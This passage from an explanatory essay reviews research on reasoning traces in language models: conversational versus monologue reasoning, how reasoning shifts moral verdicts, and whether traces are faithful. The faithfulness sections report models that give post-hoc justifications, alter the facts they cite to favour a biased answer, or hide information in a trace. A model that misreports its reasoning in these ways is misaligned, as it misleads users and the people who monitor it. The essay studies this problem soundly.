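| Llama 3.2 3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
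| Llama 3.2 3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

Both models improved faster at first with dialogue. In Qwen the two groups eventually converged, so the benefit was speed, while in Llama the gap kept growing.

But the examples may have differed in more than the number of speakers. In the dialogue printed in the paper, one persona says "Wait, let me recalculate", while the printed monologue goes straight to the solution and verifies it at the end. If these are typical, the dialogue group saw more examples of how to recover from a failed attempt. A fairer control would be a single voice that makes the same mistakes and corrects them. Kim and colleagues also presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and their abstract there mentions only an improvement over models that saw no examples, though that may be for lack of space.

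In a final experiment, models that had seen Countdown dialogues improved faster at telling true political headlines from false ones than models that had seen no examples. The experiment used 23,299 claims checked by the website PolitiFact. It had no monologue group, so any examples of careful reasoning might have worked just as well. This is the closest the study comes to a question of values, but each claim had a known answer.

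Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), which two of them wrote with Benjamin Bratton, goes further and calls the vision of AI as a single godlike mind "almost certainly wrong". According to the LessWrong essay, the evidence is compatible with at least three explanations. The model may have learned that certain patterns of speech help it reason, it may represent several distinct reasoners internally, or it may be combining competing hypotheses in a way that happens to read like conversation. Only in the second case would the model contain anything like a panel.

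### The same model as a monologue

In *DialogueReason*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe QwQ-32B's reasoning as a monologue. QwQ-32B is one of the two models in which Kim and colleagues found a society of voices. Shu, Huang and colleagues treat its repeated "Wait" as a sign that it loses track of an argument, while Kim and colleagues treat such phrases as conflict between perspectives. Both could be right about the text, but their disagreement shows how much the interpretation of a model's reasoning depends on the reader.

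Shu and colleagues tested QwQ-32B by putting up to ten unrelated questions into one prompt. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, its accuracy fell from 74.4% with one question to 26.7% with ten. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 45.7%, and the reasoning trace for ten questions was only 2.3 times as long as for one. In some traces the model jumped between questions without finishing any, and in others it answered only the first. It also tried to reuse a method from one problem on the next.

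They then used reinforcement learning to train QwQ-32B and an untuned Qwen model to reason as a dialogue, in which the model sets up agents, an environment and rules for their interaction. They report that the dialogue models did better than monologue models on the more complex combined questions. This is a plausible use for separate voices, since each can work on one question. But the combined questions had unrelated answers, and the nurse needs one verdict that takes every part of the problem into account.

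### What reasoning does to moral verdicts

None of the six benchmarks used by Kim and colleagues or the three used by Shu and colleagues tests moral judgment. Success in Countdown may not carry over to moral questions. Noticing that a sum comes to 23 instead of 32 is enough to show that the answer is wrong, but reporting isn't necessarily wrong just because the colleague could lose their job.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested how reasoning affects moral verdicts by switching it on and off in five models. The 100 scenarios included trolley problems, harmless taboo violations and current disputes such as human embryo editing. Each model judged each scenario three times in each mode and named the ethical framework behind its verdict. Madur then compared the majority answers.

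| Model | Verdict changed | Named framework changed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Reasoning changed about 5% of the verdicts overall. In every model, it changed the framework given as justification more often than the verdict. Some of these changes are probably random. When Madur repeated the same prompt in the same mode, the verdict varied on up to seven of the 100 scenarios and the framework on up to 22. Taking the majority of three runs reduces this noise. A second set of runs without reasoning would show how much remains.

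The amount of reasoning also differed by a factor of 80. Claude's 33 tokens are roughly two sentences, hardly enough for a debate among several voices. Gemini's reasoning couldn't be turned off completely, so its "off" setting meant minimal reasoning. Madur did not count voices in the traces, so the study can't show whether conversational reasoning affects verdicts differently from other reasoning.

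Without reasoning, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed with it. Madur calls the evidence suggestive, because the difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

Madur chose the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them, which is another reason for doubt. If verdicts vary at all from run to run, scenarios chosen this way will tend to show more agreement the next time. Some of the 79 unanimous scenarios should likewise lose their unanimity, and four did. The disputed scenarios gained about 27 agreeing pairs and the unanimous ones lost 16, for a net gain of about 11 pairs out of 1,000. Agreement over the whole set rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

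The clearest sign of improvement came from ten cases that Madur presented in three versions, changing details such as a person's race, religion or age. The five models gave inconsistent verdicts in nine of the 50 combinations of model and case without reasoning, and in five with it. The gain in consistency is encouraging, but it amounts to only four combinations. Madur wrote the scenarios alone and set no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the changed verdicts were better.

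*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) also finds that the effect depends on the model. It compared seven model families with and without reasoning on decisions about allocating health care. With reasoning, the models chose at random between patients in 88.0% of decisions, up from 81.5%. Two families produced most of this change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro favored one patient in 32.8% of decisions without reasoning and 1.7% with it, while GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five families rarely favored that patient with or without reasoning. A lottery may be the fairest choice between patients with equal claims, but it could also be a way to avoid a hard judgment.

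Himmelreich found that OpenAI's reasoning models were more decisive on the trolley problem than its older models, but not more utilitarian. The reasoning models never refused to answer, however he phrased the question. GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model, also gave the utilitarian answer every time when he used the original wording.

Decisiveness is a fault when a question has no determinate answer. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models that answered directly recognized such questions in 77.1% of trials, compared with 66.5% under the shortest reasoning instructions and 62.1% under the longest. Accuracy on questions that did have an answer stayed near 82% throughout. The questions were not moral ones, and most of the drop occurred between answering directly and the shortest reasoning. But if moral questions behave the same way, reasoning about an evenly balanced case may lead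 a model to an unwarranted firm verdict.

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) takes a more favorable view of reasoning, which leads to honesty according to the paper's subtitle. It measured whether models recommended deception in dilemmas that varied in how much someone would lose by being honest. As the paper acknowledges, a model that recommends honesty to someone else might still deceive under pressure.

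### Whether a trace shows how the model reached its verdict

Even when reasoning doesn't change the verdict, a trace would be useful if it showed the nurse what the advice was based on. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three ways a trace can fail to do this. The model may reach an answer first and justify it afterwards, use the text to support its computation without describing that computation, or encode information that readers can't see in the text.

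One test is to cut the trace short. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) stopped traces after each sentence and recorded the model's answer at each point. Suppose that in the nurse's case, the model recommends reporting in 80% of runs before it has written anything, in 81% after a passage on the colleague's job, and in 80% at the end. Then the argument between the two voices had almost no effect on the verdict, however lively it seems in the trace.

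A model that settles on an answer early may still give its real reasons afterwards, so settling early is a separate problem from giving false reasons. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that the two problems tend to occur on different questions. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they already leaned strongly towards it, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more likely when they leaned weakly. The 91% to 99% of verdicts that stayed the same in Madur's study could therefore be ones the model had reached before it began to reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls such answers "pre-committed" and looks for the mechanism inside the model that produces them. If the findings on weak leanings apply to moral questions, the model's reasons are least reliable in close cases, where the nurse would most want to read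 them.

Leading models also produce false reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined 15 of them and found that they sometimes changed the facts they cited between two versions of a question, in ways that supported the answer they were biased towards. In the nurse's case, such a model might describe the bottle labels as confusing when asked whether to report the error, but as clear when asked whether to stay silent.

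Moral explanations also depend on when the model writes them. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Another model sorted the reasons they gave into 16 kinds, eight based on consequences, such as the number of lives, and eight based on duties or principles, such as fairness and protecting the vulnerable. The study scored each response by taking the share of reasons based on consequences and subtracting the share based on duties. Models gave more reasons based on duties when they reasoned before deciding, and more based on consequences when they decided first and explained afterwards.

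Writing the reasons first may change how a model decides, or the model may write whatever kind of reason suits that point in a response. Either way, a single explanation is weak evidence that the model holds a particular moral theory. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found another mismatch: on a scale of moral development that ranks appeals to principle above self-interest, some of the 13 models gave high-ranking justifications for low-ranking choices.

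Researchers could test whether the voices in a trace matter by rewriting a conversational trace as a single voice, with the same facts and considerations, and having the model give a verdict from each version. If the verdicts matched, this would suggest that they depended on the considerations rather than the conversational form. Researchers could also delete everything one voice contributed to see whether its considerations affected the verdict. Kim and colleagues' steering experiment came close to this kind of test for arithmetic, but it changed the content of the traces as well as their style.

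Developers currently give users little help in judging whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. *Transparency Disclosures* found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently. Google DeepMind covers the subject in separate research papers rather than systematically in its safety reports.

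Readers are not good at finding the gaps themselves. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked people to look for errors in written moral reasoning. Participants noticed missing considerations less reliably than contradictions or invented facts, and their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had found an error. A nurse who already wanted to stay silent might trust a trace in favor of silence without noticing that it omits the next patient.
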